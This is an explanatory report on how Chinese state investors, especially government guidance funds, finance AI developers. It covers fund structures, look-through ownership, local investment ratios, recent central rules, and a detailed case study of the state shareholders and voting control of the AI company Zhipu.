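# State capital and government guidance funds in Chinese AI developers

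## State money, ownership and control: the basic terms

China's AI developers are the companies and research institutes that train the country's large AI models. The best known are DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Training a model costs a great deal before it earns anything. Some developers pay for it from a parent company's profits or a founder's fortune, but many depend on outside investors, a good share of which belong to the Chinese state. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that capital spending on AI in China will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, about 139 billion dollars.

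A state shareholder in an AI laboratory may be a city government that wants a local industry or a state-owned telecoms company that wants a supplier, and it may have no vote. A state shareholding therefore does not by itself mean that the central government runs the laboratory.

### Who "the state" is

Here, a state-linked investor means any investor controlled by a Chinese government body at any level. The term covers central ministries, provinces, cities and urban districts, as well as state-owned companies, state banks and the national social security fund. Chen (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, calls these investors a "layered matrix".

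The best-known layer is the government guidance fund, officially called a "government investment fund", which a government sets up with budget money to draw other capital into industries it favours. Under rules that the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued in January, a national fund needs the State Council's approval, provinces and cities approve their own funds, and counties and districts need approval from a higher government. A province may vet or register its cities' funds, but a city does not need the central government's approval to set one up.

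Most guidance-fund money comes from funds below the national level. In 2024, provincial guidance funds committed 128.6 billion yuan to other funds, city funds 45.6 billion, and county or district funds 44.9 billion. National funds committed 10.7 billion, under 5% of the total. These figures come from *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025), a report by the Chinese data firm Zerone (执中) with China Merchants Bank and the news service Cailianshe. National funds invest rarely and in large amounts, so a single year's figures can be misleading. In the first eleven months of 2025, the large national funds, the social security fund and the Ministry of Finance together committed 256 billion yuan, according to a second Zerone report, *领投未来 湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025).

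These investors want different things. The economist Chi Hung Kwan, in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, sorts the main ones by where their money comes from:

- Guidance funds spend public money on strategic industries and usually live for 10 to 20 years.
- Government investment platforms are companies that a government has capitalised and that also borrow, issue bonds and reinvest their gains. They try to balance policy against profit. Hefei's platform, for instance, began by financing infrastructure and later put money into the carmaker NIO and the screen maker BOE on condition that they move production or headquarters to the city.
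- State-owned companies outside finance invest the cash from their main business, mostly in technology close to it. China Mobile, the telecoms operator, bought control of a cybersecurity firm this way.

State banks are newer to this kind of investing. A pilot program lets the banks' investment companies buy shares in businesses, and in September 2024 regulators expanded it from Shanghai to 18 cities. The banking sector's commitments to funds nearly doubled that year to 110 billion yuan, according to Zerone's April 2025 report. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025) notes that these bank affiliates now also set up funds jointly with other sponsors. The social security fund is a pension reserve, so its managers have to consider returns. The State Council wants more of the reserve invested in government funds because it can be committed for a long time.

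The 2025 rules are decent evidence that the layers of government do not act as a single investor. They direct each government not to set up duplicate funds in the same industry, and they forbid funds whose purpose is to lure businesses to a locality. These rules would be unnecessary if the layers were not competing with each other.

### State-owned, state-invested, private

A company is state-owned if a government body controls it, directly or through other companies. It is state-invested if state-linked investors hold shares in it but someone else controls it. It is private if individuals or other private companies control it. A start-up can be both private and state-invested, and most of the confusion about Chinese AI laboratories comes from this overlap.

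A company can have a dozen state shareholders and still be controlled by its founders. Suppose each state shareholder holds one or two per cent, and they include a Beijing district, a fund from another province and the investment arm of a state company. Their shareholdings alone do not oblige them to vote together, and they may be competing over where the company opens its next office. The founders, meanwhile, can hold a large block of votes and fill most of the board seats.

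Control rights are votes, board seats, vetoes and management powers, and investors negotiate them in the contract, separately from the share price. The law firm Han Kun (2026) treats board composition, protective provisions (a list of decisions that need the investor's consent), information rights and redemption rights as separate terms in its survey of Chinese venture deals. A redemption right lets an investor make the company or its founders buy back the shares if a condition is not met, often a stock-market listing by a set date. It can ruin a founder financially without giving the investor any say over what the laboratory builds. Kwan reports that state funds often have to enforce such clauses now that listings have become harder.

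Small stakes can also carry more power than their size suggests. The extreme case is the special management share, a stake of about 1% that gives a state body a board seat or a veto. The size of a stake can therefore overstate or understate the state's control, and it is an even less reliable guide when the state invests through a fund.

### What a fund does to ownership

Most state money reaches start-ups through funds, which are normally partnerships. The limited partners supply nearly all the money and can lose no more than they promised to invest. The general partner manages the fund, which includes picking the companies, signing the deals and voting the fund's shares.

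Take an invented case. A city supplies 60% of a fund, and the fund holds 5% of an AI laboratory. The city's look-through share, its indirect stake in the laboratory, is the product of the two:

0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%.

If the laboratory pays out 100 million yuan in dividends, the fund receives 5 million, of which the city's share is 3 million before the manager's fees. The city therefore has a 3% claim on the laboratory's profits, but it has no direct vote at shareholders' meetings, where the general partner casts all the votes on the fund's 5% stake.

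Another layer of funds shrinks the share further. If the city holds only half of a parent fund, and the parent fund supplies the 60%, the city's look-through share drops to 1.5%. Kwan describes one such chain, a national venture fund from 2025 with a parent fund above three regional funds and many smaller funds below those. The State Council wants the lowest funds to invest directly in companies, partly to stop this nesting.

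Even the 3% is a rough measure of the city's claim on profits. In many guidance funds, the private partners first get back their money plus an agreed return, and the state partners take what remains. The city would get less than its 3% in a bad year and possibly more in a very good one.

If the city in this example owned the general partner, its look-through share would still be 3%, but it could direct all of the fund's 5% of the votes. This arrangement is the more common one in China today. State-owned managers ran about 70% of the money in the market's funds at the end of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO that Kwan cites. Judging how much control a state stake gives therefore requires finding out who owns the manager, which is often harder than finding out who supplied the money.

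Zerone's April 2025 report lists the partners in a real fund in Xiamen that has both features. Its two general partners manage all 2 billion yuan but contributed only 1 million each, or 0.1% in total. An investment company of the state bank ICBC supplied about 70%, and the city's guidance fund about 20%. One of the two general partners is also an ICBC company. The bank's money and management therefore sit in separate legal entities, though I doubt the people involved would notice the difference.

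Limited partners have some power over a fund even when its manager is independent. Han Kun's survey of fund contracts (汉坤, 2025) covers clauses on removing the general partner, on investor committees and on side letters, which are private agreements between the fund and one investor. The State Council's rules also let governments track a fund's investments and appoint observers to it. These powers can keep a fund out of a deal or push it towards local companies, but they do not give a city a vote in the laboratories the fund invests in.

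It is unclear how far officials respect the separation between owning a fund's capital and managing it. Shanghai's state-assets regulator (上海市国资委, 2026) describes this separation as the essence of such funds. But Kwan reports that a deal often needs approval from several government agencies after the fund's own investment committee has agreed to it, and that investor and manager increasingly decide together where platforms or state companies are involved. Fund managers seem to expect such involvement. Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran a field experiment on whether managers welcome government money, which the Stanford research centre SCCEI summarises in *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* The best-performing private firms disliked government money most, and interviews pointed to fear of political interference. Managers minded local governments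 less than provincial or central ones.

### The 90% figure

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Zerone data that Chen reported in July 2026. The 90% figure is useful and comes up constantly in this debate, but it is easy to read too much into it.

Zerone counts the money that institutions commit, as limited partners, to funds registered with China's fund industry association. This money may not yet have been paid into the funds, or invested by them in companies. The count also covers every industry. In Hubei province, the largest commitment of 2025 was 30 billion yuan from a state transport company to a highway fund, according to Zerone's December 2025 report. AI ranked only eighth among the sectors that guidance funds backed in 2024, by number of companies.

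The state share also depends on how "state" is defined. Zerone's figure for 2024 is 88.8%, which includes every institution that the state controls. Guidance funds, local state investors and state-backed parent funds made up 52.5 percentage points of that, and state-controlled companies, banks, insurers and similar institutions made up the other 36. Both numbers are right, but 52.5% is closer to what most people picture when they hear that the government funds Chinese start-ups.

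The state's share rose between 2021 and 2024 because private and foreign investors cut their commitments faster than the state did. Total commitments fell from about 2.0 trillion yuan to 1.28 trillion. Zerone's percentages, applied to those totals, imply that state money fell by more than a quarter, from roughly 1.58 trillion to 1.13 trillion, while other money fell by two thirds, from about 420 billion to 140 billion. Total commitments then rose to 1.4 trillion yuan in the first eleven months of 2025.

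For AI laboratories, the figure's omissions matter most. It leaves out shares that a technology company buys directly, without a fund. It also excludes profits that a company spends on its own models, so ByteDance could double its AI budget without changing the ratio. And it covers only one year's new commitments, whereas a laboratory acquires its shareholders over many years, including years when dollar funds were far more active. A count of companies gives a much lower share. About one in three Chinese start-ups took direct investment from state institutions between 2019 and 2023, according to internal data from the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. But that count leaves out state money that arrives through somebody else's fund.

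### Where the main developers get their money

National averages are therefore a poor guide to any single laboratory. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes how Zhipu and Moonshot have both raised money as part of a Beijing cluster where capital and policy support are close together. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026), by contrast, profiles the founders leading the top companies: Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek.

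DeepSeek changed category in 2026, when state-backed institutions joined its funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Company records list China Mobile and China Telecom as investors in a partnership used as the vehicle for the round, Yicai Global reported in November in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The group of developers inside private companies has also grown. The phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games company miHoYo are building models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

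The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Chief source of money |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Profits from the company's other businesses |
| Xiaomi, Meituan, miHoYo | Profits from the company's other businesses |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge-fund business until 2026; since then also outside investors, both private and state-linked |
| Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | Outside investors, with state-linked money in differing amounts |
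| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government funding |
| China Telecom's model team | The state-owned parent company |

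## How government guidance funds work

The central government and a few local governments set up the first guidance funds in the early 2000s. In 2007 the finance and science ministries wrote a framework for funds that back small technology firms, and further rules followed until 2012. Fund creation then boomed, with local governments setting up an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Central policy favoured the funds, governments could spend through them more freely than through ordinary budget lines, and local officials competed to set them up. From 2019 the average fell to 115 a year, as the economy slowed and regulators tightened the rules.

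Figures for the size of these funds vary widely because they measure different things. The funds had a total target size of 12.19 trillion yuan by 2023, according to 杨 (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*. Investors had promised 6.44 trillion yuan to 2,023 funds by 2024, according to Zhang Chi of the rating agency Lianhe (2026), in *新规破解科创投资痛点*. The cash paid in can be lower still. In Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, investors had promised more than 100 billion yuan to the funds of the city's investment group by September 2026 but had paid in only about 52 billion, according to the news service Yicai (2026), in *长钱重塑产业*.

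### One yuan, out and back

Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang province, issued unusually detailed fund rules in November 2025. Under these rules, the city's finance bureau invests money from the city budget and can put it into a fund of funds, a parent fund that invests in other funds. The city's investment group, a state company, manages this parent fund and commits the money to a sub-fund alongside other investors. The city normally supplies at most 30% of an industry fund, which backs established supply chains, or 40% of a venture fund, which backs young companies. At 30%, other investors contribute about 2.33 yuan for each yuan from the city.

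The sub-fund's manager looks for companies to invest in. Cities usually choose managers by competition, and in Jiaxing the manager and its affiliates must contribute at least 1% of the fund. 投中网's *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京* (2026) lists the terms on which a fund owned by Hangzhou's city construction group sought a manager for an AI sub-fund. The group's fund would supply up to 300 million yuan, and no more than 30% of the sub-fund's total. Applicants needed at least two successful exits, meaning past investments they had sold, and a record of backing AI companies that later went public. The sub-fund had to invest directly in companies, not through other funds. The hurdle rate, the return investors receive before the manager shares in the profit, was at least 6% a year.

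Suppose the manager charges 2% of the paid-in capital each year, Jiaxing's usual ceiling, for five years. Fees then take 10 fen (hundredths of a yuan) and the other 90 fen buy shares in start-ups. Eight years after the city paid in, the fund sells the shares for three times their cost, or 2.70 yuan. The city first gets back its 1 yuan plus 6% for each of the eight years, which adds 48 fen. That leaves 1.22 yuan of further profit. If the manager keeps a fifth of this, the city receives:

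1.00 + 0.48 + (0.80 × 1.22) = 2.46 yuan

The investment group's own fee, 0.4% to 1% a year in Jiaxing, would reduce this a little.

The fund can sell its shares on the stock market after a listing, to another investor, or back to the company. Jiaxing sends the original money and the profit to the city treasury and generally does not reinvest them. The city may give up some of its profit to the other investors if the fund has met its policy goals, but it cannot guarantee them a return or cover their losses. The time limit is usually 15 years for an industry fund, 20 for a venture fund and 8 for a stake that the city's fund buys directly, so a city that invests in an AI laboratory this way has to plan its exit from the start.

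### Who decides

Politicians decide whether to create a fund and what it is for. In Jiaxing, a city department or the investment group proposes the fund. The planning commission checks it against industrial policy, the finance bureau checks that the city can afford it, and a committee chaired by the executive vice-mayor reviews it before the city government considers it. Guangdong's 2025 draft rules would require cities to notify the province's finance and planning departments of new funds.

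The fund manager formally chooses the companies. In its January 2025 rules for government investment funds, which Chinese officials call Document No. 1, the General Office of the State Council (2025) told government departments not to use administrative means to interfere in a fund's daily management or in particular deals. Under Fujian province's May 2025 rules, departments also generally take no part in investment decisions and do not name projects.

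Officials have more say in direct deals, in which the city's own fund buys shares in a company without going through a sub-fund. In Jiaxing, the investment group can decide alone on deals below 100 million yuan. Larger deals go through the planning commission, the finance bureau and the vice-mayor's committee before reaching the city government. Leading AI laboratories raise billions, so a city with these rules could hardly buy a meaningful stake in one without involving its political leaders. Officials evidently expect the company to move to the area, since the application must also describe the support that local authorities there plan to offer, which can include land, energy quotas and school places for employees' children.

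Under the same rules, the city's fund normally holds at most 20% of a company, and it may not hold a larger stake than the controlling owner or be the largest shareholder.

A government observer can report a manager who invests outside the agreed industry. The General Office gave observers no vote or veto, though a fund's contract could give the government further rights. Beraja and colleagues describe an arrangement that gives the government more control, in which a government agency acts as the general partner and keeps a veto. Their description fits a parent fund run by the city's own company better than a sub-fund with a hired manager.

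Document No. 1 also calls for the Communist Party's leadership throughout the management of these funds, but the General Office did not explain how a manager should reconcile this with the ban on interference.

### The local investment ratio

Many cities want more from a fund than a financial return. A local investment ratio (返投, *fantou*) obliges the fund to invest a multiple of the city's contribution in that city. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion yuan at a ratio of 1.5. The fund must then invest this much locally:

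200 million × 1.5 = 300 million yuan

The city has supplied 20% of the fund's money and restricts where 30% of the fund can be invested. Excluding fees, the manager can invest the other 700 million anywhere.

If five cities each put 200 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan fund on these terms, the manager owes them 1.5 billion yuan of local investment. The manager can meet these promises only if some investments count towards two cities' totals, for instance because a company has its head office in one city and a factory in another. At a ratio of 1.5, the problem begins once cities with such clauses supply more than two thirds of a fund. This is a realistic difficulty because so much of the market's money comes from the state, although many state-linked investors attach no ratio.

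Cities compete for companies because of this arithmetic. A middling city may not have 300 million yuan worth of promising AI start-ups, so its fund manager has to find one elsewhere and persuade it to move or to open a subsidiary, which counts as local under some contracts. Other cities' fund managers have the same problem and are probably looking at the same start-ups. A sought-after company can use one city's offer to get better terms from another, or take money from several cities, as Zhipu has done. Only a higher level of government can stop this competition, because a city that dropped its clause alone would be helping to build up its rivals' industries with its own money.

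Beijing has had limited success so far in stopping funds from favoring local projects. A regulation on fair competition made it harder for cities to attract companies with cheap land and tax rebates. Some cities turned to funds instead, according to a November 2026 commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *政府投资基金需回归政策本源*. They agree on how much a fund must invest locally and screen projects by location, against central policy. By September 2026, Jinan's investment group had put more than 47 billion yuan into companies and other projects, nearly 27 billion of it (about 57%) in Jinan itself. It is unclear from these figures how much of that local investment was required by any ratio.

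### What Document No. 1 changed

The General Office's Document No. 1 set approval rules and banned funds created to attract investment, but it only "encouraged" governments to reduce or abolish local ratios. A city can therefore keep its local ratio by declaring another purpose for its fund.

The document also addresses officials' fear of losing public money. A manager who expects punishment for every failed investment will choose mature companies, or demand guarantees and redemption rights. People in the industry told Yicai that such clauses had steered state money away from the young companies that needed it. The General Office asked governments to stop judging funds on a single project or a single year, and encouraged them to excuse losses when those responsible had done their work properly. It also generally tied management fees to money paid in or invested, so a manager gains less from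 announcing a large fund.

A fund's contract must state in advance the conditions for the government's exit. If it does not, the government must get a valuation and sell at a market price. The General Office also wanted more buyers, including secondary funds, which buy other investors' stakes in existing funds.

By late 2026 Beijing had followed up mainly by tightening control over new funds. In January the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, and three ministries released working measures. Each province must draw up a list of industries for its funds, and a fund's founders must consult the planning commission at their level of government about the fund's intended field. Existing funds that overlap must adjust and wind down when their terms end. The agency also issued trial rules for evaluating where funds invest (Xinhua, *China issues government investment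 fund evaluation rules*, 2026).

In June the General Office issued wider rules for all private investment funds, announced in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026). In principle, counties and districts may no longer set up government funds, and exceptions need approval from a higher-level government. Wang Jinghua of the rating agency Dagong (2026), in *从扩规模到提质量*, expects this route to stay practically closed for one or two years. The rules also require provinces to push similar funds to merge, while Document No. 1 only encouraged such mergers.

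On local ratios and losses, the provinces have moved at different speeds. Yao Yanan (2026), in the National Business Daily article *返投归零、容亏拉满*, compares several of them:

- Sichuan set no local ratio, as a general rule, for venture funds registered in the province. For industry funds it only encourages a lower ratio or none. Managers who followed the rules can be excused even if one investment loses everything.
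- Shandong excuses investors who were diligent but missed their expected return, and applies this to state companies' funds as well as government funds.
- Anhui allows venture funds to run for 20 years and assesses their performance over three to five years.

Jinan allows a seed fund, which backs the youngest companies, to lose up to 80% of its money without holding its managers liable. The limit is 50% for other venture funds and 30% for industry funds. How much protection this offers will remain unclear until a fund has lost 80% and been audited. Some cities still signal less tolerance for losses. Guangzhou, for example, launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026 with a minimum annual return of 4%, according to *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund to Help Chinese City Become Global Vertical* (Song, 2026).

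The relief on local ratios may matter less to the large AI laboratories than it appears. Sichuan's exemption covers venture funds, which are meant for young, small companies. A laboratory worth billions of dollars is a more natural investment for an industry fund, which can still be subject to a ratio.

Local guidance funds appear to have contributed less in 2025 than in 2024, while national funds contributed far more. Guidance funds as a whole contributed 398.2 billion yuan in 2025, up 73% from 2024, according to *政策性金融的“多渠引水”之道* (Southwest Securities, 2026). National funds accounted for more than 230 billion of this, over twenty times their 2024 figure, as Beijing set up several large funds, including the national AI fund. Provincial, city and county funds therefore contributed at most 168 billion. In 2024 they had committed about 219 billion, by Zerone's count. If the two counts are comparable,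 the local total fell by nearly a quarter. Document No. 1 may have made local governments more careful, but strained budgets would also have reduced their spending.

### Money outside the budget

A city can also invest through its state companies. Chongqing's rules of February 2026 separate government investment funds, which use budget money, from funds that state companies finance themselves. In principle, Document No. 1 covers a state company's fund only if the government gave the company capital specifically for that purpose. Song reports that Guangzhou's state companies had set up and managed more than 500 funds by the end of 2025. Nearly 200 of them, with a combined size of over 160 billion yuan, had AI as a main target. That is eight times the size of the city's new AI fund. To address this gap in Document No. 1's coverage, the June 2026 rules instruct state companies to stop setting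 up funds indiscriminately.

Guidance funds exist to attract "social capital", which in Document No. 1 means any funding from outside the government budget, as Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in the English translation he edited. The term includes money from state-owned oil companies and state banks, although English-speaking readers tend to take it to mean private money.

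When a city reports that each yuan of its budget drew in two more, those two yuan may also be state money. No private investor contributed to the first 10 billion yuan of a technology fund in Shaanxi province. According to 投中网, the social security fund supplied 40%, an affiliate of the Bank of China 20%, and local state companies the other 40%. Guangzhou's officials present their AI fund as a small public investment that will attract a large amount of private capital. The city and its districts will supply at most 40% of the fund, so that description will be accurate only if private investors supply much of the other 60%.

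### Where the money went

Beraja and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out which companies receive this money. They combined records from two investment databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource, with company registrations from the data firm Tianyancha. Because 73% of the money passed through other funds before reaching a company, they traced shareholder records through up to four layers, until they could link more than 90% of the money to businesses that make or sell something. They identified 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

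The paper's introduction gives 912 billion dollars as the amount the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023, but its data section gives the same figure as their total capital. AI companies received 184 billion dollars between 2000 and 2023, or 23% of the money invested. Since this implies a total of about 800 billion dollars, the percentage probably refers to money that the researchers could trace to companies, and the 912 billion to the larger pool.

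According to the paper, about 1.4 million companies in the national register have an AI-related keyword in their business description. Government funds invested in 9,623 of them, or 0.7%, and 4,115 of those also received private venture capital. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the paper, describes the 23% as going to 1.4 million AI-related firms, but a paragraph later mentions just over 9,000 AI firms.

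The keywords are broad and include "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and most of these companies are not involved in training large language models. The data also end in 2023, before DeepSeek and its rivals raised most of their outside money. The 184 billion dollars is therefore not an estimate of state investment in AI laboratories.

Government funds chose companies that had produced less software than those private funds chose. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much as government-backed ones. The government-backed companies' software output then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but it started and ended lower. The government invested first in about 71% of the companies that had both kinds of investor. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in a company directly than when its money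 had come through another fund.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors learn something useful from a government's choice, perhaps that the company fits coming policy. This is plausible, but the order of investment doesn't prove it. Government venture funds often have instructions to invest early. If they invest in a company's second year and private funds prefer to wait until the fourth, government money will come first even if it doesn't influence private investors. Government funds may also pick companies that private investors were going to back anyway. The 71% covers only companies that received both kinds of money, so it leaves out those that took government money and never found a private investor.

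The stronger response to direct investments is better evidence, since it suggests that private investors care about the government's choice and not just its money. But officials may invest directly in the companies they already consider most promising, or also support those companies with contracts or permits. A convincing test would need companies that received or missed government money by chance, for instance because a city's fund ran out. The researchers write that they cannot identify the mechanism.

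### How managers and investors see the state

For *Investing with the Government* (2023), Colonnelli, Li and Liu worked with Zero2IPO in late 2019 to survey leading fund managers and the investors who supply funds with money. About 43% of those approached responded, giving a sample of 688 managers and 312 investors. Each manager rated 20 invented investor profiles from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the profiles at random, so that investors with government ties were on average no richer or better located than those without. To encourage honest answers, Zero2IPO promised to use the managers' ratings to introduce them to real investors.

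The table shows how much a government tie changed a profile's rating. The average rating was 6.45.

| Managers responding | Investor's tie | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | Any government | −0.114 |
| All | Central government | −0.327 |
| All | Provincial government | −0.112 |
| All | Local government | +0.105 (not statistically significant) |
| Private | Any government | −0.173 |
| Partly or wholly government-owned | Any government | +0.016 (not statistically significant) |

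Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a government tie, based on comparing the penalty for government ties with the bonus managers gave to large investors. This figure makes a mild dislike look dramatic, because the average effect is only about 6% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. The contrast between private and government-owned managers becomes less certain once the researchers account for some managers giving generally higher ratings than others. The ranking of central, provincial and local government holds up better.

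The investors, most of them at least partly government-owned, in turn rated hypothetical fund managers. They rated managers who already had government investors 0.65 points higher, against an average rating of 4.28. Private investors responded similarly. Government investors therefore seem more attractive to other investors than to the managers who have to work with them.

In practice, government-owned investors partnered with government-owned managers about 1.6 times as often as expected by chance. This may reflect favouritism, or, as Colonnelli and colleagues suggest, the best private managers may have turned the government down.

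In a 2021 follow-up survey of 361 of the managers, interference in investment decisions was the top disadvantage of government investors, and support from local government was the top advantage. Nearly three quarters of the 127 usable replies to an earlier open-ended question also mentioned interference.

This is good evidence that governments try to influence which companies a fund backs. Neither study measured whether a government changed what a company did after the investment. Beraja and colleagues counted software products, and Colonnelli and colleagues questioned fund managers rather than founders. A city may well get an AI laboratory to open an office in return for its investment, but neither study shows a guidance fund deciding what a laboratory trains or whom it works with.

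A city also does not need to own shares in a company to offer the help that managers value most, such as faster permits and lower taxes, or, presumably, to withhold it.

The experiment also dates from 2019, when managers had more alternatives to government money. Today a manager who dislikes government money may have to take it anyway. A laboratory that can fund itself, or that has many willing private investors, can refuse much more easily.

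## Local state stakes in start-ups: Zhipu, Moonshot, StepFun and MiniMax

Zhipu has the best-documented state shareholders of any Chinese AI start-up, because its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong required it to disclose its owners. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in June 2019. Registered in English as Knowledge Atlas Technology, it trains the GLM models and sells them to businesses and individual users. In January 2025 the US government added it to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it. In 2025 it had revenue of 724 million yuan and lost 4.718 billion yuan, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026).

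### The city deals of 2025

Between March and July 2025, Zhipu announced about 3 billion yuan of investment involving investors from five cities. Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) lists the investments in order. A round of more than 1 billion yuan in March included two Hangzhou state investors. Zhuhai Huafa, a state company in the southern city of Zhuhai, and Chengdu's high-tech zone also invested. Beijing's AI fund followed in April. In July, Zhipu announced 1 billion yuan from Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, which belong to Shanghai's Pudong district.

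Zhipu's prospectus, which it filed with the Hong Kong exchange on 30 December 2025, records how much of this money became shares.

| City | Announced in 2025 (million yuan) | Traceable in the prospectus (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Over 1,000, including other investors | 350 from a city fund, and about 100 from a fund that appears to belong to Shangcheng district |
| Zhuhai | 500 | 500 |
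| Chengdu | 300 | 300 |
| Beijing | 200 | 200 |
| Shanghai | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | About 3,000 | About 1,950 |

Adding up the headline figures therefore overstates the cities' money by about half. The Hangzhou figure covered a whole round, including other investors' money. The Shanghai gap is harder to explain. A fund backed by Pudong bought shares for 500 million yuan in May 2025, and its holding had not grown by the end of the year, so the July announcement may have included a second instalment that was paid later or not at all.

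Zhuhai's fund first invested by buying convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, for 100 million yuan in January and 400 million in March. The notes became shares in May at the price per share that the other investors in the round paid.

State funds invested almost as much in December 2024 as in the better-known deals of 2025. A fund owned by Beijing's Haidian district invested 500 million yuan, and one owned by the city's Daxing district invested 300 million. A Tianjin fund called Haihe Fuxin Youda invested 950 million, more than any of the five cities did in 2025. About two thirds of that fund's capital came from Wuqing, a suburban district of Tianjin.

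### What the cities got in return

The agreements between Zhipu and its city investors are private, so the best evidence of what the cities demanded is where the company set up subsidiaries. The prospectus lists wholly owned subsidiaries in Tianjin, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai. But a subsidiary can be a research centre with hundreds of staff or only a registered address, and Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Nanjing, Shenzhen and Huangshi, which do not appear among its large state investors.

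Zhipu registered its Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024, two months before the Tianjin fund's investment closed. The subsidiary's registered capital, which is the amount its owner promises to put in, was 950 million yuan, exactly what the fund invested. Zhipu therefore seems to have agreed to put the whole investment back into Tianjin. Wuqing contributed about 631 million of the fund's 950 million, so the ratio of Zhipu's local investment to Wuqing's contribution would be almost exactly 1.5. That ratio could be a coincidence, but the matching 950 million figures are much less likely to be.

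There is less evidence for the other cities. Sina's *智谱AI上市首日涨超13%,四川籍创始人已在川落地两大AI项目* (2026) credits Zhipu's Sichuan-born founder with two AI projects in the province, whose capital is Chengdu. Beijing already had Zhipu's headquarters. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents the company's listing as proof that the city leads in large models, which gives officials a result they can report.

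Some governments mainly wanted a profit. The government of Nantong, a city north of Shanghai with no obvious connection to Zhipu, celebrated Zhipu's listing as the first by a company in one district's two-year-old fund of funds (*Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone*, 2026). The notice describes the fund as entering a phase of investment returns. Such a fund normally invests through other funds, so a district can have money in an AI laboratory without being named as an investor.

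### Adding up the state's stakes

The prospectus describes the backers of most holders of 1% or more. The table lists the holders that have a state-controlled manager or mostly state money, plus one smaller fund, Junlian Jinfan, whose partners the prospectus also names.

| Fund | Government behind it | Before listing | After listing | Who controls the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 2.05% | 1.88% | The district |
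| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai city | 2.05% | 1.88% | The city |
| Dachen Chuanghong | Hunan province | 2.04% | 1.87% | The province |
| Beijing AI fund | Beijing city | 1.98% | 1.81% | The city, jointly with the private firm Qiming |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | Hangzhou city | 1.44% | 1.31% | The city |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 1.23% | 1.13% | The district |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu high-tech zone | 1.23% | 1.13% | The zone |
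| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | 3.90% | 3.57% | A private firm |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 2.05% | 1.88% | A private firm |
| Social Security Zhongguancun | National social security fund | 1.66% | 1.52% | Legend Capital, a private firm |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen city | 0.44% | 0.40% | Legend Capital |
| **Total** | | **20.1%** | **18.4%** | |

Government bodies control the managers of the first seven funds in the table, alone or jointly. These funds together held 12.0% of Zhipu before its listing and 11.0% after it. The other four held 8.0% before and 7.4% after. Their money comes mostly from the state, but private firms vote their shares. The Tianjin fund, which has the largest single holding in the table, is one of these four.

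Dachen Chuanghong is the reverse case, because Hunan province controls the company that manages the fund, but that company supplied only about 4% of the capital. The rest came from 49 partners, none with more than 30%, and how much of that money is public depends on who those partners are.

The state's look-through share was about 17% before the listing, including the city of Kunshan's 30% interest in one of Qiming's funds. These totals are minimums. Several smaller shareholders, including a fund linked to a state telecoms equipment group, have names that suggest a state owner and could add a few percentage points.

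Zhipu raised 8.36 billion yuan before listing. The eleven state-linked funds in the table supplied about 4.2 billion of it, or half, but received a fifth of the company because they invested late, at higher prices. Most of the city funds paid 60.52 yuan a share, while an investor in 2021 paid the equivalent of 6.65.

One shareholder, Prosperity7, belongs to a foreign state. It is owned by the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's national oil company and held 1.23% before the listing, the same percentage as Chengdu.

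### Who controls the votes

Five of Zhipu's founders and three partnerships signed an agreement in April 2023 to vote as a group. The group held 33.0% of the shares before the listing, nearly three times the block that state-controlled managers could vote.

The chairman, Liu Debing, controls most of the votes within the group. His personal stake was only 0.2%, but he casts the votes on another 25.0% as general partner of all three partnerships. Tang Jie, the better-known founder, held 6.7%. Two of the partnerships hold shares for employees, who are limited partners with a claim on the profits, as a city is when it invests in a fund that someone else manages.

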